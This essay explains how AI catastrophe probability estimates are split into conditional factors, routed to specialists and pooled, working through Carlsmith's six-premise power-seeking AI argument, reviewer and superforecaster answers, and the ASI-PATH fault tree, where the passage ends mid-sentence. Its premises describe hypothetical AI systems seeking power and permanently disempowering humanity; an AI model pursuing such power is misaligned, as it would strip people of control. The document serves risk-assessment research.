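# Sending the parts of an AI risk estimate to different specialists and weighting their answers

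## How a risk estimate is split and its parts given to specialists

An AI risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a defined harm by a given date. The harm can range from a billion dollars of extra cyberattack damage in one year to the death of most of humanity. Nothing like the latter has ever happened, so its probability has to come from people's judgement rather than a count of past cases. Researchers often try to make that judgement more rigorous by splitting the overall probability into sub-questions, called factors, and estimating each one separately. Some factors concern machine learning, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given year, and others concern economics, such as whether firms will find it worthwhile to use those systems. Routing means giving each factor only to specialists, people with research or professional experience in its field.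 An organiser then combines their answers into one number.

Regulators have begun to ask for risk estimates without specifying how to make them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point to the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, which calls on developers to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them. The oldest candidate method is to split the estimate into parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, was the first large attempt to break the failure of a complex machine into smaller events, assign each a probability and combine the probabilities into an estimate for the whole.

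### The chain

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. For three events, the rule for combining them is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Let A be "by 2040 AI systems can do most of the work that people now do at a computer", B "within five years of that, most large firms hand such work to them", and C "those systems then cause a catastrophe". The multiplication rule holds for any three events, even if they depend on one another, but each specialist must estimate the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5, B has a probability of 0.65 given A, and B cannot happen without A. The unconditional probability of B is then 0.325. An economist who gives this figure has already allowed for the chance that the systems never arrive. An organiser who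 multiplies it by 0.5 counts that doubt twice and gets about 0.16, half the correct probability of A and B together.

The product also covers only one path to catastrophe. A catastrophe from a system that a single laboratory builds and never sells would satisfy A and C without B, so someone has to estimate that path separately and add its probability. Discussion at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts suggested that many current methods amount to lower bounds on the risk because they cover only some scenarios.

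*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) surveys work on human extinction and global catastrophe, where chains of this kind are common. It cites Hellman, who multiplied the probabilities of four successive events to estimate the chance of nuclear war from something like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Others estimated the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Two groups used this model and got results more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Splitting a question therefore doesn't by itself bring estimates closer together, because the result depends almost entirely on the numbers that go in, and so on who supplies them.

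*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a chain of three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) quotes this chain.

### Which field owns which factor

Two kinds of factor belong fairly clearly to machine learning: what AI will be able to do by a given date, and how hard it is to build a system that reliably does what its developers intend (alignment). Researchers who train models have seen evidence on both that outsiders have not.

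Economists are better placed than machine-learning researchers to answer questions about what happens once a system exists. These include how strong the incentive is to deploy it despite known faults, how fast it spreads from the first firms to the rest, and how it affects employment, wages and growth. Economists can draw on the long record of earlier technologies, which machine-learning researchers have no special training in interpreting.

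Many factors belong to neither field. Whether thieves could steal a model is a question for security specialists, and whether governments would intervene in time is one for people who study politics. Loss of control, where a system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it, is partly a machine learning question, but it also depends on how institutions behave under pressure. In the chain from Wisakanto and colleagues, the first factor is plainly about machine learning. The second, misuse, is about criminals and states, and the third might need an epidemiologist or a power-grid engineer, depending on the harm. No factor in the chain obviously calls for an economist.

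The parts also don't divide cleanly between specialties. What AI can do by 2040 depends partly on how much firms spend on chips, which is an economic question, and the speed of adoption depends partly on how reliable the systems are.

### Five steps

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the overall probability into a chain of factors.
2. Define each factor: what counts as a yes, by what date, and what the person answering should take for granted.
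3. Choose a panel for each factor, meaning the group of people who will answer it.
4. Pool the answers within each panel into a single answer.
5. Join the pooled answers across panels, normally by multiplying them.

Each step involves choices that change the final number. In the first, a finer split gives specialists questions closer to what they know, but it also creates more links between factors to consider. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs among five factors and forty-five among ten, and most current models treat all the factors as independent (the UK food security study, discussed later, covers when that is safe). In the second step, the problem is vague wording. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object to forecasts that use terms such as "significantly", because hardly any outcome could prove them wrong.

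The fifth step is harder when specialists give ranges instead of single numbers. Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, produces a range that is far too wide, because the factors are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. Beard and colleagues warn against this. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value from each factor's range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to see how the products spread out.

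Murray and colleagues have published the most complete method for AI risk. Its six steps are to define scenarios, break each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how those indicators change each part, and combine the results by simulation. None of these steps involves assigning different parts to people from different fields. No published estimate of AI risk seems to include all five steps in the list above, though people working on nuclear reactors, climate economics and food supply have each completed more of them.

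### Why bother with specialists

The parts of a risk estimate are sent to different specialists because nobody is an expert in all the factors. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues ran said that few people have deep knowledge of a risk domain, and that fewer still also understand AI development well enough. Murray and colleagues faced the same shortage, which led them to try language models as stand-ins for human estimators.

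The workshop participants, however, thought a person needs both kinds of knowledge to give a meaningful estimate, which is a problem for routing. If that is right, an economist who knows little about AI will answer the adoption question badly, and so will a machine-learning researcher who knows little about firms. The condition in the conditional probability can solve this problem by supplying the machine learning as a premise. For example, an economist could be asked, "Suppose software can do everything a remote accountant does, at a tenth of the cost. What share of large firms would rely on it within five years?" The economist can work on that without any view of when such software will exist. How well this works depends on the second step. If the premise leaves out how often the software makes mistakes, or who is liable for them, the economist has to guess about AI again.

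*Confidence, consensus and aggregation* (Hill, 2023) gives an example from central banking that shows how much routing can change an answer. A committee of two has to judge whether a rise in interest rates will have only a limited effect on both the labour market and real estate. Laura, a labour market specialist, puts the probability of a limited effect at 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, puts it at 0.1 for labour and 0.9 for real estate. Each of them gives 0.09 for "both". Any weighted average of those two answers is also 0.09, so the committee appears to agree, although its members disagree about the probabilities for both labour and real estate.

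Hill observes that listening to each member on their own sector would suggest a higher probability. If the two effects are independent, as each member's own figures imply (0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09), Laura's 0.9 for labour and Ray's 0.9 for real estate multiply to 0.81. This is nine times the 0.09 from each member's own figures, although no one has changed their estimates.

However, 0.81 is better than 0.09 only if Laura knows the labour market so much better than Ray that his opinion of it deserves no weight. Routing gives people no weight on any factor outside their field, whereas ordinary pooling gives each person the same weight on every issue and so cannot account for Laura knowing more about one sector than the other. Hill proposes a compromise in which members report how confident they are in each judgement, and the group's view gives more weight to the judgements that people hold firmly.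 Another compromise is to let people choose which factors they assess, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 272 experts rated most aspects of a risk only in domains they said they knew.

### A worked example

Take the three events from before. Two machine-learning specialists answer the first factor, the probability that the systems exist by 2040. One says 0.6 and the other 0.3, and the organiser gives the first person twice the weight of the second:

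(2/3 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.5

Two economists take the second factor, wide deployment if the systems exist. They say 0.8 and 0.5, and with equal weights the result is 0.65. A third panel, of people who study security, politics and loss of control, puts the probability of catastrophe given both at 0.05. The product is

0.5 × 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.01625

or about 1.6%.

Changing the weights within the machine-learning panel can only move the total between about 1%, if the organiser ignores the first specialist, and just under 2%, if the organiser ignores the second. The third panel's answer can change the total more. If its members had said 0.01 instead of 0.05, the total would be 0.3%. Expertise in machine learning or economics is of little help in estimating this factor.

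The organiser pooled each panel's answers first and then multiplied the pooled results. When every reviewer answers every question, as the six reviewers of Carlsmith's premises did, one could instead multiply each reviewer's answers and pool the totals. Beard and colleagues point out that the two methods can give substantially different results. When questions are routed to separate panels, only the first method is possible, because no panel member has a total to pool.

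### Three ways to pool

The averages in the example are linear pools. A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool takes the average on a different scale. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. The organiser averages the log-odds and then turns the result back into a probability:

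log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ log(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

The median is simpler than either. The organiser sorts the answers by size and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of answers.

When answers are close together, the choice of pooling method hardly matters. Using logarithmic pools in both of the first two panels would move the total in the worked example from 1.6% to 1.7%. The choice matters a great deal when one person's answer is tiny. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) uses the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. The table adds a third person who says 1% and gives everyone equal weight.

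| Rule | 50% and 0.1% | 50%, 1% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 25% | 17% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3% | 2% |
| Median | 25% | 1% |

If the third panel in the worked example had consisted of the two people in the first column, the same opinions would give an overall risk of about 8% with a linear pool and 1% with a logarithmic one.

The gap arises because 0.1% and 1% are nearly equal on the ordinary scale but far apart on the log-odds scale. A linear pool of two people's answers is never less than half the higher one, however sure the other person is that the event won't happen. Neyman and Roughgarden defend the logarithmic pool using calibration, the match between a person's stated probabilities and how often the events occur. They argue that a calibrated person who says 0.1% must have strong evidence, whereas an answer of 50% reflects no evidence either way, so the pooled answer should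 be close to the confident one.

That defence is weaker for catastrophes than for most questions. An answer of 50% expresses no evidence only if one starts from even odds. Someone who starts out thinking catastrophes are rare and still arrives at 50% is claiming to have a great deal of evidence. The defence also assumes calibration, and nobody has a record of catastrophes against which to check it. If the person who said 0.1% was merely overconfident, the logarithmic pool passes most of that overconfidence on to the combined estimate. In the extreme case, a single answer of exactly zero makes the combined estimate zero.

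The practical evidence still tends to favour the logarithmic pool. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), cites findings that it typically does better than the linear pool on real forecasts, and that the linear pool often beats more elaborate methods, which tend to fit the noise in past data. Those comparisons used questions whose answers later became known, but for a factor like the third one in the example, it seems most sensible to calculate both pools and treat a large gap between them as a sign that the panel disagrees too much for one number to represent it.

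### Where weights come from

In both weighted formulas, a weight represents the quality of a person's judgement, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). An organiser can set the weights in several ways.

- Equal weights count every member the same and require no information about anyone.
- Credentials favour people with higher degrees, more publications or more years in the field.
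- Self-rating asks members how well they know the subject.
- Ratings by colleagues ask the members the same thing about one another.
- Track record rewards accurate forecasts in the past, and it is how organisers pick superforecasters, generalists whom they choose for their results and not for a field.
- Test questions come from the specialist's own field and have answers that the organiser knows or will soon learn, so that people who come closer to the truth get more weight, as in the case of the economists and the social cost of carbon.
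- The organiser's own judgement is the last resort, and it enters anyway whenever someone decides whom to invite.

The first three alternatives to equal weights are similar to one another and not very informative. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated themselves and each other, then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed them, and answered again. Self-ratings agreed closely with colleagues' ratings (overall correlation 0.85), even in workshops where participants had heard only a one-minute introduction from each of the others. Ratings also tended to rise with years of experience.

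The ratings did not reliably predict accuracy. After discussion, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops, where a negative figure means that highly rated people were more accurate. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but the groups had only 13 to 25 members, so a modest link could easily have been missed. In four of the six workshops, the highly rated people were somewhat more accurate. Reputation may well carry a little information about who is right, but it carries much less than the participants believed. The plain average of the group after discussion was about as accurate as its most respected member, or more so.

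The remaining options are track records and test questions, which measure accuracy directly. Beard and colleagues accept that weighting by test questions has beaten simple averaging in several studies, but they doubt that this carries over to existential risk, because nobody knows how success on short-term questions relates to success on long-term ones. They add that superforecasters' advantage shrank considerably on questions more than a year ahead. The objection is weaker for some factors than for others. An organiser can test economists on how quickly firms took up earlier kinds of software, and machine-learning specialists on next year's benchmark results, and both tests bear at least some resemblance to the factor being estimated. It is hard to think of a test question that resembles the probability of catastrophe once the systems exist and firms use them widely.

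## Carlsmith's six premises, where every reviewer received the whole chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split the danger that humans lose control of advanced AI into six premises and assigned them a chain of conditional probabilities. Open Philanthropy sent the report to outside reviewers and later paid a group of superforecasters to go through the same premises. Each person received the whole chain, so there was no routing. But most of the answers are public, premise by premise, so anyone can recombine them and see how routing would have changed the total.

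### The six premises

The premises concern AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain by holding power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His premises, with his original figures, are that by 2070:

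1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
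5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had (95%).

Every figure after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the multiplication rule applies:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit one of the premises, for example if someone builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity rather than a strong incentive. He also warned readers not to rely on the numbers. With low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note to the report that raised the total to more than 10%,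 but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

### Which field each premise belongs to

Premise 1 is mostly a machine-learning question. Carlsmith's 65% is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other Open Philanthropy investigations and by expert opinion. Whether building the AI systems will be "financially feasible" is partly an economic question, since it depends on what computing will cost and how much firms will spend on it.

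Most of the doubt about premise 2 is technical, even though the premise looks like one for an economist. An economist could say whether firms would pay for automated research or business strategy. Carlsmith's 20% doubt is about whether that work requires planning and strategic awareness, or whether collections of narrow, specialised systems could do it. Both questions matter because of how he uses "incentive". If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, then in his sense there is an incentive to build flammable tables. An organiser would therefore have to split the premise before assigning it, so that an economist could estimate the demand for the work and a machine-learning researcher could estimate the probability that only APS systems can do it.

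Premise 3 also combines questions from different fields. The difficulty of controlling what a system aims at is a machine learning question. Whether a system whose aims are in doubt still looks attractive to deploy depends on regulation, legal liability and public backlash. Carlsmith's figure is as low as 40% partly because he expects these pressures to make companies cautious.

Premise 4 is largely about economics and politics. Carlsmith's reasons for it are that many actors will be able to deploy such systems, the least careful will go first, the others will feel pressure to follow, and most of the harm from a failure would fall on people other than the deployer. His reasons against it are market pressure, regulation and the chance that smaller accidents will have served as a warning.

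Premise 5 depends on whether governments and companies could still regain control after a disaster. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, disputed Carlsmith's view of this in a long written exchange. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, a warning that cost about $10 trillion and that he thought would not even lead governments to stop risky virus research. Carlsmith replied that the public and governments reacted strongly to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. Someone who studies how states respond to disasters could probably judge between these examples better than either Soares or Carlsmith.

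Premise 6 falls under ethics because it depends on how good or bad a future run by such systems would be. Carlsmith wrote that he had not thought about this very much.

One of Carlsmith's six premises is almost entirely a machine learning question, and so are large parts of two others, but none is purely an economics question. Dividing the premises among specialists would take at least four kinds of expert, and the premises would need some rewriting first.

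### The reviewers and their answers

Open Philanthropy gave reviewers a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and told them to read the report, summarise its argument, name what they found unconvincing, comment on the definitions and put rough probabilities on the claims. It said a loose sense of their view was enough.

Twelve reviewers' answers are public. The reviewers include several philosophers and people who work on AI safety and forecasting. Nine gave a figure for all six premises. Soares answered a shorter chain of premises, and two others left one premise blank.

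The reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% (David Thorstad, a philosopher) to more than 77% (Soares), a more than millionfold difference. They disagreed most about premises 1, 3 and 5. Answers for premise 1 ranged from 10% to over 99%. For premise 3, Thorstad gave 0.1%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected advanced AI around 2030, gave 75%. For premise 5, Thorstad gave 0.5% and Kokotajlo gave 95%.

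Splitting an estimate shows where two people disagree. Multiplying Kokotajlo's six answers gives about 44%, and multiplying those of Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gives 0.4%, so the totals differ by a factor of about 107. The difficulty of alignment accounts for a factor of 5, disempowerment for about 3 and feasibility for 2.6. The other three premises together account for a factor of less than 3. If the two wanted to settle their disagreement, they should start with alignment, where a machine-learning panel could help.

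Garfinkel wrote that he found it hard to put a probability on the central claim because he was unsure which futures would count as permanent disempowerment. One example was a world in which emulations of human brains hold nearly all the power. He also thought that an APS system might be a large collection of simpler models working together like a corporation, and suggested that knowledge of how institutions go wrong would then be more useful than knowledge of neural networks. So an organiser who chooses a panel for premise 3 has already taken a view on what these systems will look like.

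### The superforecasters

For a second review, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters. The superforecasters first completed nearly the same questionnaire alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Good Judgment took the median for each question. It labelled some participants as AI experts and others as non-experts, but everyone received the full chain of questions. One expert gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things.

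The table sets their medians beside Carlsmith's original figures and the medians of the nine reviewers who answered every premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Nine reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 65% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 63% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
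| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Median of people's own totals | – | 3.5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They thought it likely that people would build powerful systems with poorly controlled aims, but unlikely that this would cause a disaster humanity could not reverse. All these answers date from 2021 to 2023, and people would probably give a higher figure for the first premise now.

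Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the forecasters' estimates. Their written arguments did not persuade him, and he was unsure how much to defer to them on questions decades away, where their record is thinner (the section on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament discusses their accuracy). He was even less inclined to defer on premise 6, which he regarded as largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting. This is an informal kind of routing, since he gave a group's answer less weight on a factor outside its expertise.

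The same people also answered a more direct pair of questions. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, which is more than double their overall answer of 1% for the six premises and about twelve times the product of their six medians.

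Splitting may not account for the whole gap, because the questions also differ in other ways. The direct question allows 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen. It also covers any catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, including those that would violate one of Carlsmith's premises. And the forecasters must have considered AGI a higher bar than an APS system, because they gave it half the probability. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that a long chain of premises pulls estimates down.

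### Whether to pool first or multiply first

The superforecasters' medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5% (0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40). Even if they had been certain of the first three premises, the product of all six would be only half of the 1% they gave overall. Both figures come from the same people and questionnaire, but they differ because the 1% pools people's totals, whereas the product pools their answers to each premise and then multiplies.

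The labour and real estate specialists from Hill's central bank example show how this happens. Each of them gave 0.09 for the two sectors together, so the average of their products is 0.09. But their average for each sector is 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25. For two factors and equal weights, the general relation is:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance measures whether people who give high answers on one factor also give high answers on the other. Laura and Ray do the opposite, so their covariance is −0.16 and the average of their products is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If the same people are pessimistic about everything, the covariance is positive and the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages.

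Applying both orders to the nine reviewers' answers shows how large the effect is in practice.

| How to pool | Multiply each person's answers, then pool | Pool each premise, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11% | 6% |
| Median | 3.5% | 10% |
| Geometric mean | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With the arithmetic mean, pooling the answers to each premise before multiplying halves the result. Averaging the reviewers' totals instead gives 11%, and almost three quarters of that comes from Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, who both gave high answers on nearly every premise. Pooling first averages their high answers with the other reviewers' lower ones before the premises are multiplied.

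Taking the median answer for each premise before multiplying nearly triples the result. Several reviewers strongly doubted one or two premises, but not the same ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave only 25% for the first premise, while an anonymous reviewer gave 90% for the first and 10% for the fourth. Such doubts make most reviewers' totals small, but they have little effect on the median for each premise because only a minority doubted any one premise. The superforecasters' medians went the other way, and the published medians alone aren't enough to explain why. Some superforecasters may also have given a total that was not the product of their own six answers, as Kokotajlo did when he gave 65% although his answers multiply to 44%.

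The geometric mean (multiply the nine numbers and take the ninth root) gives the same result in either order, but it doesn't solve the problem because it is too sensitive to a single very low answer. Without Thorstad, one of the nine reviewers, the result would be 4.7%, and including his answer cuts it by a factor of four.

A routed estimate can only use the right-hand column, and routing also hides how answers to different premises covary. If Kokotajlo had answered only premise 3 and Aschenbrenner only premise 1, no one could tell whether pessimists about alignment are also pessimists about timing. For the nine reviewers, the order alone changes the mean or the median by a factor of two or three. A routed estimate built from a handful of people's answers is therefore probably uncertain by at least that much, in addition to any disagreement within the panels.

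### Re-routing the published answers

The following calculation shows what the total would have been if each of the two groups had answered only some of the premises. It is an illustration and not anyone's estimate. The reviewers were not a panel of machine-learning researchers, the superforecasters were not a panel of economists, and nobody in either group agreed to have their answers combined this way.

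Suppose premises 1 and 3 count as machine learning, and the other four go to people who study economies and institutions. With the nine reviewers' medians for machine learning and the superforecasters' medians for the rest, the chain is

(0.65 × 0.65) × (0.90 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2%. With the groups the other way round, it is

(0.80 × 0.58) × (0.80 × 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

or about 10%. The two assignments differ by a factor of 55.

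Hardly any of this difference comes from the machine-learning premises. The reviewers' answers to those two multiply to 0.42 and the superforecasters' to 0.46, so the choice of group barely changes the total. Moving the mixed incentive premise to the machine-learning side also changes little, giving totals of 0.2% and 12%. But the groups' combined answers to the last three premises differ by a factor of 57. Premise 5 has the largest effect. Replacing only the superforecasters' 5% for that premise with the reviewers' 50% would raise the superforecasters' total from 0.2% to 2%.

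An organiser with a limited budget for finding specialists should therefore spend most of it on premises 4 and 5, though it is least obvious who the specialists are for those two. Readers can try other combinations in an interactive version of Carlsmith's model, which the next section describes.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers thought that multiplying a chain of probabilities made the answer too low, regardless of who supplied them. Soares calls this the multi-stage (or "multiple-stage") fallacy. He argued that most people feel a reasonable person should be uncertain about each step, so they choose probabilities not too far from 50%. With *n* steps, that habit pushes the product towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.5%, and three give 12.5%. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and he worried that it reflected the number of steps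 more than the evidence.

Soares also argues that if the first few steps of a story come true, whatever made them come true has probably made the later ones more likely too. Someone who properly imagines the earlier steps having happened should therefore give much higher figures for the later ones, often close to 100%. Soares tried this on himself. He gave 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-step version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. His quick answers for the six-step version multiplied to 69%. The longer chain gave a lower number for the same claim, even though he was on guard against the effect.

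Carlsmith had foreseen part of this. His report lists two possible biases: people may struggle to imagine the earlier premises as true, and they may be reluctant to give very high probabilities. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, as he partly acknowledged, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. He also pointed out that estimating a claim without splitting it can create a different bias by hiding how many separate things have to happen.

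His replies to Soares develop that last point. In his view, a claim should be split into as many steps as it has. The claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them needs a separate estimate for each event, and a low answer is correct. He thought that if one hidden cause would make several steps true together, that cause should become a premise, and he suggested a very fast rise in AI capabilities or general incompetence in society's response as candidates. He also conceded that he was thinking of revising premise 5, because a trillion dollars of AI damage might be more closely tied to full disempowerment than he had assumed.

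Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about which outcome should be modelled as requiring every condition to hold. Carlsmith had reframed his chain to estimate the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, and got about 95%. But in that version humanity survives if any one of the steps fails, so the bias is still there and now favours survival. Soares proposed a chain in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that proves fairly easy, and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. That is fair, but the same objection applies to his own chain, because catastrophe could also happen without all six of his premises, and he says himself that his total is a lower bound.

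Lifland made a related objection. Readers of the premises tend to picture one AI system, or a few, and ask whether these would get out of control, but lasting safety requires a state in which no one deploys one that would. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance of at least one release would be 64%. Lifland suggested that people also estimate how likely the world is to reach a stable, safe state. Carlsmith thought that the broad form of this suggestion would bring in too much else, such as deliberate misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI, but he agreed that his report could have stressed the need for such a state. Lifland's own answers to the six premises still multiply to a high estimate, 30%.

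Soares's criticism fits Carlsmith's original estimate better than it fits the superforecasters'. Six answers near 50% would give about 1.5%, but the superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%. That product is low because they gave low figures for three premises, especially the 5% for disempowerment. Soares's point about conditions could still apply to them. Premise 5 assumes a world in which misaligned systems are already in wide use and have done more than a trillion dollars of damage. A person who answers with today's world in mind will give too low a figure. Good Judgment seems to have taken this problem seriously, since it also asked forecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly.

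Routing could make this better or worse. A specialist who receives only premise 5, with its conditions written out as a scenario, doesn't have to work through four uncertain premises first and may find it easier to accept the scenario as given. But that specialist hasn't thought about how the world got into this state, and may miss what the earlier premises imply about how competent its governments are. The organiser can write some of these implications into the scenario, but would then be deciding them for the specialist.

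### Experiments on splitting

Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* advises forecasters to break a big question into sub-questions, "estimate each one independently" and recombine them. The word "independently" could mislead forecasters working on a chain of conditional probabilities, because each answer has to take the earlier ones as given.

The most detailed experiment tested estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten quantities to estimate, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. The researchers randomly assigned people either to estimate the quantity directly or to estimate several parts and multiply them. They measured error as the ratio between the estimate and the truth, so 1 is perfect and 10 means the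 estimate was ten times too high or too low.

Splitting questions into parts made estimates much more accurate for very large numbers that people had little feel for. The typical error for car accidents fell from a factor of 93 to less than 2, and for the area of the United States from 34 to less than 2. For smaller numbers, splitting made estimates worse in three cases out of four. The worst case was the number of Argentine immigrants to the United States each year, where the error rose from a factor of 5 to 47. Splitting that question gave people several hard questions instead of one, because they disagreed as much about each part as about the whole.

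MacGregor and Armstrong list three conditions under which splitting an estimate should work: the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't tend to go in the same direction. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, likewise advises splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. Carlsmith's chain meets the first condition. It meets the second for premises 1 and 2, where forecasters can use trends in computing and evidence of what firms buy, but premise 5 doesn't seem any easier to estimate than the original question.

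The third condition offers an argument for routing. If one person's answers are all 20% too high, multiplying two of them gives a product 44% too high, and multiplying six gives about three times the correct value. A single reviewer's mood or outlook can easily push every answer in the same direction, as Carlsmith noticed when his own estimate drifted. Separate panels don't share a mood, and if their errors were independent, with some too high and others too low, six errors of about 20% would typically multiply to a factor of about 1.6. That advantage disappears if all the panels work from the same mistaken background paper.

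Two older works deal with probabilities directly. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and through a related event. To judge whether A is true, a person estimates how likely A is if B is true and how likely it is if B is false, and then weights the two by the probability of B:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

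The answers that went through B were more accurate, and more consistent when the students took the test again. The proposed explanation is that combining several judgements evens out random errors and makes the result less extreme. Ravinder and colleagues had already given a formula for how the random error of the combined answer depends on the errors of its parts, in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*.

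These results support Carlsmith's method less than they might seem to. The formula above is a weighted average of two cases, so each case dilutes errors in the other, whereas a chain is a product, so every error carries through to the final estimate. The formula also counts the cases where B is false, which a chain leaves out. If people become less extreme, that helps on general knowledge questions, where overconfidence is common, but Soares's complaint about chains is that people aren't extreme enough on the later steps. These experiments don't test whether chains of conditional probabilities improve forecasts of single events.

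Recent work with AI forecasters combines the parts differently. A prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) tells a language model to write one to five sub-questions, each with its own background and rules for deciding the answer. Other forecasters answer these without knowing the main question. The first forecaster then makes the final judgement, using their answers as evidence instead of simply multiplying them. The same design would work with human specialists. One person could then account for paths the sub-questions leave out and for links between them, but the final number would depend on that person's judgement of the whole.

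## Two catastrophe models with adjustable weights on experts

Researchers have built at least two models of AI catastrophe in which the user can change how much weight each expert gets. In ASI-PATH (2017), an expert can have a different weight on each factor, so the user can route each factor to the experts who specialize in it. In the MTAIR model (2023), each expert has one weight for the whole chain, which rules out routing. The user can still see how wide disagreement among experts affects a product of probabilities.

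### ASI-PATH and the three disputes

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) examines a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across a wide range of tasks. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that such a system might take over the world, and Goertzel criticised several of the book's arguments.

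ASI-PATH is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and branches down into the events that would cause it. Barrett and Baum drew its structure from published work on the subject in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). The simplified version from 2017 has two branches with three factors each. One branch covers how an AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world:

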